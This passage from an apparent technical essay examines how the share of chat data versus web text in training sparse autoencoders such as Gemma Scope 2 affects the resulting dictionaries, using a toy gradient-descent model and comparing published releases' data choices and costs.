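Gemma Scope 2 trained its dictionaries on web text first and then on conversations. A mixture ratio describes a run that shuffles the two together. The percentage of chat tokens can still be calculated for Gemma Scope 2, but a shuffled run with the same percentage could produce a very different dictionary.

A toy model with a single weight $w$ makes the difference clear. Let the loss be $(w-u)^2$ on web text and $(w-v)^2$ on chat data, so that $u$ and $v$ are the best values for each. Training on a mixture with chat share $a$ ends at

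$$w=(1-a)\,u+a\,v$$

Now suppose that training on web text has already brought the weight to $u$, and the developer continues with $n$ steps of gradient descent on chat data alone, at learning rate $\eta$. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to $v$ by $1-2\eta$, so the weight ends at

$$w=(1-2\eta)^n\,u+\left[1-(1-2\eta)^n\right]v$$

This is the same result as a mixture with a chat share of

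$$a_{\text{effective}}=1-(1-2\eta)^n$$

With $\eta=0.0005$, 1,000 steps on chat data have the same effect as training on a mixture that is 63% chat. If the first stage, on web text, lasted a million steps of the same size, chat data makes up only 0.1% of the total. After 5,000 steps on chat data, the effective share is above 99%, but the actual share is only 0.5%. If the stages were reversed, the actual share would be the same, but the weight would be fit mainly to web text.

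In a real SAE, the effective share would also differ between latents. A latent that never activates in conversations gets almost no training in the second stage and keeps nearly all of what it learned from web text, while one that activates on every control token can change a lot. The formula also assumes a simpler training algorithm than developers use, so it can't be used to calculate the missing ratio for Gemma Scope 2. Developers have to report the text, the number of tokens and the learning rate for each stage to describe a two-stage run properly.

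### Custom, convenience and the best ratio

Developers often reuse earlier settings, so a ratio that appears in several releases is not necessarily a good one. McDougall and colleagues largely kept the method of the first Gemma Scope, and OpenMOSS returned to SlimPajama for its second release. Goodfire took most of its training settings from Anthropic. According to its card, *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80* uses a recipe matched to one by Karvonen. Treating each release as independent evidence for web text would therefore count some decisions more than once.

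The supply of conversations also limits how much chat data developers can use. Goodfire and Google DeepMind used LMSYS-Chat-1M, from which Kissane's team took 400 million tokens. To train on those tokens alone for 8 billion tokens, the usual amount for Gemma Scope, a developer would have to use each one 20 times. If each were used only once, chat would make up 5% of the training data. Generating new replies, as in Gemma Scope 2, increases the supply but takes more compute and still requires suitable prompts.

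Cost is a weaker reason not to compare ratios of chat data to web text. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations for Gemma Scope, including about 100 tebibytes, from 8 billion tokens, for each layer and site of Gemma 2 9B. They found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost no more than a tenth as much as generating them again. A developer could store web and chat activations separately and mix them in different proportions. For one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 400 million tokens of conversation would add only about 5 tebibytes. The main expense would be training a separate SAE for each ratio.

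None of these papers and cards gives scores for several ratios of chat data to web text. The shares they state are 0%, 50% and 100%, which look more like convenient choices than the result of a search. A search would find the best ratio only for a particular purpose, dictionary width and number of training tokens. For example, a company that steers assistants can accept poor reconstruction of web pages that would be unacceptable to a researcher who wants one dictionary for documents and conversations.

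The stated ratios also include nothing between 0% and 50% chat data. By the frequency argument, the first few percent could matter most, but Goodfire's experience suggests that a small share might not provide enough examples in a short run. Training SAEs of the same width and L0 on shares such as 1%, 5% and 20%, each at two token budgets, would test both ideas.
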